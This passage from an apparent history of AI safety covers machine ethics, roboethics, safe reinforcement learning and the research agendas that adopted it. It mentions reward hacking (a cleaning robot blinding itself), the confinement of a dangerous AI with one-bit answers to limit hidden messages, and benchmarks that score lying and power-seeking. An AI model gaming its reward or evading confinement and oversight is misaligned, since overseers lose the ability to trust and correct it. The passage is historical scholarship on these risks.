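Anderson and colleagues report that four training cases were enough to cover all 18 cases that the dilemma allows. The result is modest because the right answers came from two bioethicists' published views and from the project's own ethicist. A person also makes most of the moral judgment before the program runs, when deciding how autonomous a refusal is. The team deliberately made the program an adviser because they thought the public would accept advice more easily than machines that act on their own moral judgment. An adviser can also return hard cases to its user.

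The project meets Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception if judged by its stated aim, since the first reason the team gives is preventing harm by machines. But the system they built advises people on how to treat patients. It would make a machine safer only if someone later built its rule into a machine that acts, which was the team's long-term goal.

### Friendly AI as a branch of machine ethics

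Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) described machine ethics as a safety field in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, writing that it "seeks to make artificial agents safer" as they spread through society. They criticized machine ethicists for typically assuming that agents would have less autonomy than humans, and that people would develop them step by step and keep them within human society. They thought these assumptions described the near future well but need not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

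Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, went further and presented their own work as machine ethics. In November 2011 they announced a chapter titled *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*. They published it in 2012 as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, in a volume that Moor edited with three others.

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, take whatever moral principles it receives, and enforce them literally throughout the universe. They use it to test what would happen if someone gave a vastly powerful machine one of the theories machine ethicists were discussing:

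- A machine told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience.
- A machine told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone.
- A machine told to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground.

In their view, rules work no better. If programmers add rules outside the machine's goals, the machine will look for ways around them. If programmers put a rule such as "do not harm humans" inside the goals, they have to define "harm" and "humans" precisely, which brings back the original difficulty.

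They also reject learning from cases, because a machine may pick up the wrong pattern. They repeat a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognize shadows.

Muehlhauser and Helm did not run this test on MedEthEx. They listed Ross's duties, citing the Andersons and Armen, among the theories they had no space for, and invited readers to try the test themselves. The objection to learning from cases still applies to MedEthEx. Anderson and colleagues admit that one of their four conditions covers much more than the case that produced it. They assume that similar cases have the same answer until someone finds an exception. A person can quickly check all 18 possible cases,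 but nobody could check every case for a machine that keeps creating new situations.

Muehlhauser and Helm propose giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They point out that people often have desires about their desires, as when someone wants cake and also wants to stop wanting it. They credit Yudkowsky with suggesting such a theory, called coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004 "as an approach to machine ethics". They list unsolved problems, including whose values to use and whether different people's values would converge, and ask philosophers, economists and neuroscientists to help. They thus thought machine ethics researchers were asking the right question, and they quote Moor's remark that more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics.

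*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) follows the same usage, referring to the "challenges of machine ethics" in a survey that ranges from chess programs to superhuman minds. Some philosophers accepted the connection, including Boyles (2018), whose *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents* presented artificial moral agents as a response to the worry that human values might not survive a singularity.

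In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said he was skeptical about the singularity and thought that machines capable of following moral principles were still a long way off. In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather agreed that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to behave well, but found the Singularity Institute's analysis insufficient and proposed another way to make such a machine ethical.

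### Yampolskiy's argument

In October 2011, at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, Yampolskiy presented his proposal to replace machine ethics with safety engineering. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, developed the argument in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*. Some parts of their argument are much stronger than others.

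Yampolskiy and Fox begin by complaining that machine ethics has made no real progress. They say most of its papers only argue over which school of ethics to install, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. This may be true of the average paper, but the Andersons had a working program by 2006. Yampolskiy and Fox classify the Andersons' approach as "deontological", meaning that it judges actions by rules and duties, although the list of duties the Andersons took from Ross includes two that come from utilitarianism.

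They also say that machine ethicists discuss machines of roughly human intelligence or below, although the greatest danger comes from machines far more intelligent than people. Law and trade can keep agents of similar power honest, because each has something to fear and to gain from the others. A machine much stronger than the state would have no reason to fear punishment and would need nothing people could offer, so they conclude that its good behavior would have to come from its goals. This part of the argument is sound if such machines are possible. It shows that machine ethicists had left out an important case, as Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had already complained.

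Their most distinctive claim is that people should not want machines to reason morally. Passing the moral Turing test shows that a machine can predict what people will say, but the machine may have no motive to act accordingly. People need a machine that is "inherently stable and safe", they argue, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions. In Moor's terms, such a machine would be an implicit ethical agent.

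However, their positive proposal requires an explicit one. They want an AI that maximizes what humans value, and they warn that a machine that pursues one value and neglects the rest would be disastrous. The AI's goal system therefore has to take account of "the entire ensemble of human values". Proving that a goal will survive self-improvement does not show that the goal is good, so somebody must still find out what those values are and represent them in the machine. This is the machine ethicists' problem on a much larger scale.

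Yampolskiy and Fox also discuss keeping a dangerous AI confined and asking it only "safe questions", whose answers a person could check without its help. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the machine which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message. Experts would review each question before anyone put it to the machine. Although Yampolskiy and Fox called the field misguided, they wanted these experts to know "the latest developments in machine ethics".

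By this point their position had softened. Yampolskiy's 2011 abstract rejected machines making ethical decisions. The later one rejects attributing moral agency and rights to all intelligent machines, something few machine ethicists had proposed. The text proposes extending philosophical discussion to superintelligence and supplementing it with applied science. Even in 2011 the separation was incomplete, since Yampolskiy gave "Machine Ethics" as a keyword for a companion chapter in the conference volume, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*

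### Diana Gordon's adaptive agents

A new science looks more credible if people have already started working on it. Yampolskiy and Fox write that work on AI safety engineering has begun, and they cite three publications, all by Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who later published as Gordon-Spears and Spears. The earliest is *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998), which she presented at a machine-learning conference.

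Gordon's fullest account of the problem is *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). A designer cannot foresee everything an agent will meet, so the agent has to learn, but learning makes its behavior harder to predict. Her answer was to check the agent again each time it learns:

1. A person or an evolutionary algorithm produces a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the conditions for moving between them.
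2. Before anyone deploys the agent, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach, to find out whether a required property always holds. If plan S satisfies property P, one writes S ⊨ P. If it doesn't, the checker supplies a counterexample and the designers repair the plan.
3. In the field, the agent alters its plan to deal with something unexpected.
4. The agent runs the check again. If the new plan breaks the property, the agent tries a different alteration or repairs the plan.

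Her running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples, the other carries them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. A designer might require that the second rover never try to hand over samples while the lander is transmitting. If one machine changes its behavior, the combined plan may violate this requirement even though each separate plan looks harmless.

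Rechecking everything takes too long, because the time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change cannot break certain classes of property, so an agent that makes only those changes can skip the check. For other changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could affect. In her tests, one of these algorithms ran up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

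Gordon was thinking of accidents like one she recounts from 1991, when AT&T put its own generators on New York's power grid to help with a shortage. This caused a local overload that cut off the company's power, brought down its communications network, and halted air travel across the country. People had made that adjustment by hand, but she expected software agents to make such adjustments in future.

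She also wrote that she was answering Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms", which is much better evidence of that paper's influence than its 2009 reprint. She adopted their question and gave "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a property, but her methods came from formal verification, which engineers already used for safety-critical systems. Her work therefore has a strong claim to count as AI safety in both aim and method.

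Gordon's work also resembles what Yampolskiy wanted, a system that changes itself and can still show that it is safe. But her agents have a finite number of states, a person can state the required property exactly, and no agent is trying to escape the check. In their abstract, Yampolskiy and Fox reject attempts to make AIs safe by "constraining their behavior", which is what Gordon did. They cite her 2003 publication twice, once among the imitations and critiques of Asimov's laws and again as the beginning of safety engineering. Her work shows that someone had studied a similar problem, but its place in a list of citations is weak evidence that Yampolskiy's proposal grew out of it.

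### Replies and other criticisms

Formosa and Ryan defend moral machines against two other critics, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, but Yampolskiy also raises several of the same objections. One is that nobody can decide what to program because people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree about a good deal, for instance that killing for fun is wrong, and that doctors and armies already have widely accepted professional principles. They answer the objection that nobody can define ethics in computational form by arguing that machines learned to play Go like experts even though nobody could write down how to do it.

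These are good answers for a machine that works in one hospital or on one road, but they do not help with a machine that could act anywhere without effective opposition, where a small error in its values could matter a great deal. Formosa and Ryan are mainly defending the first kind of machine and Yampolskiy is worried about the second, so both could be right.

Their example also shows how little moral competence an explicit ethical agent may have. They describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number to maximize happiness. They think someone could probably build a very simple version now, but leave open whether anyone should.

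Miles Brundage criticized machine ethics on different grounds in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), which appeared in the same journal as Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper. He argued that machine ethics might make good behavior more likely but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. His criticism counts more against Yampolskiy than against the Andersons, who never promised a guarantee.

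The roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) pointed out in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a robot needs to predict what will help or hurt a person in order to behave ethically, and can use the same predictions to do harm. They programmed a robot to help people, then found they could easily make it competitive or aggressive instead. Good moral reasoning therefore does not protect people if an attacker or a careless owner can change the robot's goals.

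### Where histories put the field

Neither of the 2025 origin stories starts with machine ethics; one begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the other with safety engineering. The 2023 history by Burden and co-authors covers "AI existential safety." A historian using that scope would have no reason to discuss MedEthEx but would have reason to discuss Muehlhauser and Helm, who had called their work machine ethics, so only part of the machine ethics field would be included.

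The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* has adjacent sections on machine ethics, artificial moral agents, and a possible superintelligence. Vanderelst and Winfield list machine ethics among the efforts that people concerned about AI's risks had called for. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton treat it as safety work for the near future, which would make it a precursor of their own work, while Yampolskiy treats it as a competing approach.

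Some machine ethicists have themselves distinguished their subject from safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define moral reasoning in robots as "going beyond safety and security decisions". Formosa and Ryan say that nobody disputes the need for safe and reliable machines, and they reserve the name "artificial moral agent" for machines that do more. On these definitions, safety is the uncontroversial part of good design, and machine ethics concerns what goes beyond it. A historian who leaves machine ethics out of AI safety can therefore cite machine ethicists in support.

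Yampolskiy and Fox saw a different problem from the one machine ethics addressed, but this does not fully explain why Yampolskiy wanted a separate field, since Muehlhauser and Helm saw the same problem and kept the old name. The Singularity Institute published both papers within about a year of each other, so the choice of label did not follow from belonging to one group. Yampolskiy's wording suggests two further reasons. First, he wanted a "new science" with mathematical proof, and he described machine ethics as disputes among philosophers. Second, an engineer who wants computer scientists' attention can gain from that contrast, as Tyndall did. This second reason is an inference from the text, since Yampolskiy does not say that he chose the label to gain standing. He also presented the proposal to philosophers, in a volume whose papers all went through two rounds of review, according to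 its editor Müller (2012), so distance from philosophy cannot have been his only concern.

### Roboethics

Roboethics concerns the duties of the people who design, make and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio introduced the word in the early 2000s and led a group of European researchers who published a *Roboethics Roadmap* in 2006. They surveyed the kinds of robots then in use or development, including household, medical and military robots, and asked what problems each would create for people. They looked about ten years ahead and judged it too early to deal with robots that might have consciousness or free will.

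Yampolskiy and Fox list roboethics with machine ethics, robot rights and Friendly AI, but their main objection does not apply to roboethics because Veruggio was not asking robots to make ethical decisions. A rule requiring a manufacturer to test a surgical robot properly works the same way whether or not the robot can reason about morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia is more accurate here because it separates the ethics of AI as a tool that people make and use from the ethics of machines that act as moral subjects.

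Whether roboethics counts as AI safety depends on the definition used, not on the argument over machine ethics. Much of it aims to prevent harm from robots, so the Safety Conception would include that part. Its ten-year horizon puts it outside the Catastrophic Conception. Its subject matter is closer to AI ethics and regulation than to technical alignment research, so those are the first places to look for its successors.

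### The return of the question

Once language models could discuss moral problems in ordinary language, alignment researchers took up questions that machine ethicists had been asking since 2000. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment has a technical part, how to give a system values, and a normative part, which values to give it. He argued that the aim should be to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which doesn't require first discovering the true moral theory. Gabriel treated moral disagreement as a political problem with possible solutions, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox had used it as a reason against choosing any single moral code.

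Some researchers also revived the name "machine ethics". In the 2020 paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict common moral judgments about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday right and wrong. They concluded that "progress can be made on machine ethics today" and called the work a step toward AI aligned with human values. Yampolskiy and Fox's objection to the moral Turing test applies to the dataset too, because a model can predict a judgment without acting on it, and scores on such tests tend to rise with general ability.

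Alexander Pan and colleagues came closer to testing conduct in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how often an agent lies, harms others or seeks power while pursuing its goals. They described machine ethics as designing agents that are both safer and more capable. The Andersons would probably have recognized the purpose of this work, but hardly its definition of machine ethics.

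Delphi bears the clearest resemblance to MedEthEx. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments and first presented it in 2021 in *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. Like the Andersons fifteen years earlier, they drew on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of deriving moral principles from considered judgments about particular cases. Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied that a model trained on what people say about right and wrong produces a summary of opinion, which its users may mistake for moral authority. MedEthEx had a similar weakness on a smaller scale, but it relied on a few bioethicists' judgments about one question, and anyone could read its four conditions. Readers of Delphi's answers had no comparable rule to inspect. In a 2025 account in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang's team called the subject "machine moral judgement".

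AI companies now write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines a few absolute prohibitions with a general preference for good judgment over rules. Training then has to turn the document into behavior, so the result resembles the hybrids that Wallach and Allen favored. The constitution doesn't mention machine ethicists, but it has no scholarly bibliography, so this is poor evidence that its drafters did not know the field. The drafters ask the model to be ethical, but for now they give higher priority to not undermining human oversight, because training might go wrong and leave a model with bad values that it mistakes for good ones.

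## Safe reinforcement learning and the research agendas that claimed it

Machine ethicists tried to give machines the right values. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) mostly took a machine's goal as given and tried to keep the machine from doing damage while it learned to reach that goal. They had worked on this for about twenty years, mainly with robots and control systems in mind, when AI safety agendas began to list it among the problems of AI safety.

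### Worst cases and constraints

Researchers usually model a learning agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

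R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The usual aim in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) pointed out the problems with judging a policy by its average return and proposed the minimax criterion, which judges it by its worst possible return instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces one of Heger's examples, which compares two policies. If we leave out a term they share, the first has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while the second has an expected return of 310 and never returns less than that. The minimax criterion therefore favors the second policy, even though its expected return is slightly lower.

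Heger also adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. If the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the minimax version changes its estimate as follows:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ], with the maximum taken over the next actions a′

The estimate starts high and can only fall, so one bad experience lowers it permanently. García and Fernández report a later test near a simulated cliff in which this pessimism did more harm than good. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) also found the worst-case rule too restrictive for most purposes.

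Another approach still optimizes the average but adds a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studies a single controller that must minimize one cost while keeping others within bounds. The examples came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, which differ in the bandwidth they need and the delays they tolerate. A controller must decide which calls to admit. Some network operators promised customers that delays and losses would stay below agreed limits.

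In reinforcement learning, each step brings a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ, and the designer sets a limit d:

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy with an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, and a slow policy with a return of 7 and a cost of 0.05. The limit is 0.1. The fast policy breaks it, and the slow policy stays well inside it. The robot can do better by choosing between them at random before each run. If it picks the fast policy with probability p, the constraint is

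0.3p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.1

which gives p ≤ 0.2. At p = 0.2 the expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6.

Programmers often solve such problems by maximizing return minus λ times cost, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Here both policies score 6.4 at λ = 12. The fast policy scores higher when λ is smaller, and the slow policy scores higher when it is larger.

The designer decides what the cost stands for. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, defined risk as the probability of entering an undesirable or dangerous "error state", and looked for good policies whose risk stayed below a chosen threshold. If the robot's costs are accident probabilities, the mixture has an accident in 10% of runs overall, but the one run in five that uses the fast policy has a 30% risk of an accident. García and Fernández similarly object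 that constrained methods in general do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and add that the threshold is hard to choose.

### Exploring without breaking the machine

A limit on the finished policy doesn't protect an agent that is still learning, because the agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noticed that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption makes every mistake reversible, so it fails for a helicopter that can't take off again after crashing while learning to fly.

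They required the agent to keep a way home. The designer picks a safety level δ and supposes that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets from S_T back to its starting state) ≥ δ

The probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, and a single return policy has to cover every possibility. Suppose a rover is about to enter a valley that certainly has an exit, but the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal. A route home exists either way, but the rover has only a one-half chance of taking it.

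Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. The planner averages the possible maps into one, then subtracts a penalty that grows with how much they differ. In the valley, the averaged map gives each turn a one-half chance of success and the penalty is one half, so the turn scores zero. The planner will reject some exploration that is safe enough, but any exploration it accepts is at least δ-safe according to the agent's own beliefs.

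Moldovan and Abbeel's last step is to solve a constrained Markov decision process, for which they cite Altman. A technique that Altman had applied to telephone and data traffic thus became part of safe exploration. In simulations on Martian terrain, their agent explored better than standard methods. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) addressed the same Martian problem for a rover that could climb 30-degree slopes, with the safety limit set at 25 degrees. A version that avoided steep slopes but did not plan for the return could get stuck.

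### García and Fernández name a subfield

García and Fernández's survey gathered this scattered work in 2015. They defined safe RL as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning or use. They divided it into two branches:

- Changing the criterion. The agent maximizes something other than plain expected return, such as the worst case, return minus a penalty for risk, or return under constraints.
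- Changing the exploration. The agent keeps the usual criterion but avoids dangerous experiments, either by using outside knowledge, such as a teacher's advice or demonstrations, or by measuring the risk of each action.

García and Fernández's survey itself classified earlier work retroactively. "We call this subfield within RL, Safe Reinforcement Learning," they wrote, and they noted that it had no established taxonomy. They admitted that some of the methods were not designed for risky tasks. One example is the winning entry in the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition, which started from copies of a teacher's error-free flying. The judges scored only performance after learning. García and Fernández included the entry because crashes carry large negative rewards, so a high-scoring helicopter must have crashed less often. They classified it by its effect, which is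 a looser criterion than its designer's intent.

When AI safety writers adopted safe reinforcement learning, the category was only about a year old, though the research in it was older.

### The agendas

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's 2015 agenda accompanied an open letter that 8,600 people had signed by the following year. The agenda sorted technical work on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Much of it proposed extending existing work to more autonomous systems, since computer scientists had studied verification and security for decades.

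Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went into more technical detail. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
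- Scalable oversight: the robot has to tell lost phones from litter, but people can check its choices only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot cleans an office with harsh methods it learned in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and refers readers to García and Fernández's survey for a full review. Its own shorter account covers risk-sensitive criteria, learning from demonstrations, practice in simulation, staying within regions where mistakes are recoverable, and oversight by a trusted policy or a person. The survey had already covered most of these.

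Amodei and colleagues added a concern about scale. A programmer can tell a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, because there are only a few ways to crash and the programmer knows them. But nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong when an agent runs a power grid. They also noted that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks.

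Roytburg and Miller credit this agenda with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries into technical problems. Their account fits reward hacking and side effects, where Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work, but not safe exploration, which roboticists had already stated mathematically without referring to superintelligence.

Amodei and colleagues discuss other communities in a section called "Related Efforts", which shows where they drew the boundary in 2016.

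| Who | What Amodei and colleagues credit | How they set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on cyber-physical systems | Formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, and work on traffic control | Little attention to modern machine learning, for which formal verification is often not feasible |
| "Futurist community", including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Work on human preferences and on safety problems in very advanced AI | MIRI's work is more philosophical and seldom applies to modern machine learning |
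| Earlier calls for safety research | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's agenda; Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper | The first is briefer on accidents, and the second mainly concerns classical planning |
| Researchers on privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy | Urgent work that overlaps with accidents | Separate topics |

Safe RL is missing from the table because Amodei and colleagues already covered it in the main text, as machine-learning research on accidents. They list control theorists as an outside community, but their discussions of side effects and distributional shift use reachability analysis, a control technique for checking which states a system can get into. They say they divided the work by whether it applies to modern machine learning. This criterion excludes MIRI but includes risk-sensitive control methods that economists and engineers had developed since the 1970s,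 even though MIRI's aims were closer to AI safety than theirs on any definition.

Amodei and colleagues knew Weld and Etzioni's paper and described it accurately. Their citation is evidence that they recognized a resemblance, but not that they got the problem from it. In their section on side effects, the earlier discussion they mention is Stuart Armstrong's 2012 writing on "low impact agents", and they say that informal posts by two members of their own team inspired parts of the agenda.

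Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make discussion too speculative. Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the landmark paper of a field that it defined by long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Taken literally, that definition would make the paper's example of a robot with a wet mop a problem about AGI.

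*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three others, reorganized the field under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Two of his co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had worked on the 2016 agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the two agendas as complementary and the later one as wider in scope, because it adds monitoring and systemic effects. But safe exploration, one of the five problems on the 2016 list, lost its own heading in 2021 and became much less prominent.

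### Critch and Krueger's narrower test

Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted to know which research would help humanity survive. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length, although they were familiar with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's agenda on superintelligence and discussed both.

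"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" examines 29 research directions, each chosen for its potential to improve existential safety. The directions did not have to be relevant only to safety or ethics, and the paper says people will probably pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. This selection tests future usefulness, unlike the five rules that historians use. A direction can pass even if nobody working on it has ever thought about extinction, and including it does not imply that its past belongs to AI safety.

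Critch and Krueger also distinguished safety from existential safety. A method that protects people from today's self-driving cars might also help make more powerful systems safe, but if it doesn't carry over, it could give people a false sense of security.

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* gave ten areas scores that he called entirely subjective. For helpfulness, accountability and interpretability in machine learning got 8 out of 10, side-effect minimization got 4, and robustness to changing conditions, the fifth of the 2016 problems, got 1. The list did not include safe RL or safe exploration.

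Critch gave robustness a low score partly because companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so industry will fund this research anyway. In Critch's view, progress on it mostly helps companies deploy AI sooner. Critch doesn't extend this reasoning to safe RL, but it could apply to much of that field, since a robot maker wants a robot that doesn't wreck itself. The argument depends on companies bearing the cost of accidents. A manufacturer will pay for research to avoid losing its own helicopter, but may pay too little to prevent harm to strangers.

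Critch defined AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, from those of self-driving cars to those of superintelligence, with existential safety as an extreme special case. Safe RL clearly fits that definition. Someone could therefore agree with Critch that an area deserves a low score for helping human survival and still include it in a history of AI safety.

### Benchmarks and a missing literature

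Two benchmarks made the claim on safe RL more concrete. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments that each isolate one safety problem. In the safe exploration environment, an agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Agents receive a visible reward, but researchers may also score them on a hidden performance measure to catch those that earn reward by misbehaving. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move around a three-dimensional space and try to avoid hazards.

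Safety Gym is directly connected to both the 2016 agenda, which Amodei had led, and the older work. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning, a framework they credited to Altman, as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. Safety Gym gives each agent a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe behavior, as in the delivery robot example.

The 2023 history by Burden and co-authors, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, includes both benchmarks, along with SafeLife, which tests for side effects. Its notes cite neither *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nor any of the earlier researchers (Heger, Altman, Moldovan and Abbeel, and García and Fernández). A reader would learn that researchers built tests of safe exploration in 2017 and 2019, but not that research on the problem had been published before then.

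Burden and co-authors set out to tell the history of AI existential safety. That scope explains why they leave out work that mostly had nothing to do with existential safety, but not why they include the benchmarks. They write that the benchmarks are also useful for self-driving cars and other robots that work around people, and much of the omitted work was meant for those uses. They describe the field before 2014 as largely theoretical and say that it became more empirical after the growth of deep learning. This is fair for the community around Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it would be wrong for safe exploration, since Moldovan and Abbeel were running experiments in 2012.

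Dean and colleagues trace the history of AI safety from the founders of AI through game theory to fears of a technological singularity, and they place control theory in the separate history of robotics. Safe RL doesn't fit neatly into either history, because its mathematics came from control theory and many of its later benchmarks came from AI safety groups.

Both histories follow communities rather than problems, so they have the same gap. People who study existential risk appear from the beginning, but a roboticist's work appears only once someone in that community adopts it. Two histories are a small sample, though, and a citation can be missing for mundane reasons such as a word limit.

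### Why the agendas reached for existing work

Amodei and colleagues said they wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and that they expected practical research to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. If an industrial robot and a far more powerful future agent can fail in the same way, it makes sense to study the failure on the robot.

Respectability is harder to establish as a motive, although Krueger later said it was why "AI safety" widened around 2015. Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on the 2016 agenda, so he was closer to its writing than most commentators. They also acknowledge critics who found talk of superintelligence imprecise, but they say they chose their examples to make the discussion more productive, and they don't mention status. In the acknowledgments, they thank prominent effective altruists as well as machine-learning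 researchers, and they note that Paul Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2015 open letter.

Critch and Krueger discussed the motive more directly in 2020, writing that science-fiction portrayals had deterred some academics from the subject. They also thought that researchers whose work bears on existential safety tend to explain it through smaller, more concrete problems. They welcomed this overlap because it could lead to collaboration. Critch wrote separately that uniting people under the phrase "AI safety" might seem useful for building a coalition, but he warned against treating the phrase as a synonym for existential safety.

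Recruitment was also an open aim. Critch hoped to help students and established researchers who were considering a change of field, and Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. None of these authors says they included safe RL to recruit the people who worked on it. But Critch thought the growth of AI safety, broadly understood, had brought more attention to robustness in reinforcement learning between 2015 and 2020. If he was right, the existing subfield also gained from being associated with AI safety.

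### Helicopters, feed tanks and taxes

Safe RL researchers mostly worked on other problems, often how to protect the machine itself. García and Fernández introduce the subject with situations "in which the safety of the agent is particularly important", and their example is an expensive robot. They had earlier tested their own algorithm, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. Geibel and Wysotzki applied theirs to a feed tank in a chemical plant. Another project in their survey used constrained reinforcement learning to improve tax collection in New York State within legal and staffing limits.

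This continued after the agendas appeared. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gu, Yang and colleagues attribute the demand for safe RL to self-driving cars and robotics, and they note that safe control has a long history.

These facts count strongly against the Catastrophic Conception, since feed tanks and tax offices are not future systems that threaten humanity. They count much less against the broader Safety Conception. García and Fernández wrote about damage to the agent, the learning system "or external entities", so their subject included harm to others, though not always as the main part. A researcher who wants to keep a helicopter from crashing is trying to prevent harm from a learning machine, even if they have never heard of AI safety.

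But the case for inclusion varies from work to work. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* fails a test based on aim, because its constraint might limit the delay on a phone line, which is hardly a harm. It easily passes the test of causal influence, because Moldovan and Abbeel used it and Safety Gym builds on it. The tax system passes neither test, since it shares only a method with AI safety. Moldovan and Abbeel have the strongest claim of the group, because they defined the problem, wanted to prevent damage, and are cited in the 2016 agenda.

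A historian who counts all of "safe RL" as AI safety will include some work whose only connection to safety is a mathematical constraint.

### Constraints on language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, later applied the constrained objective to language models. The researchers asked people to judge separately how helpful and how harmful a model's answers were. They used these judgments to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the language model to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. During training, the weight λ on harm rises when the average harm score is above the limit and falls when it is below.

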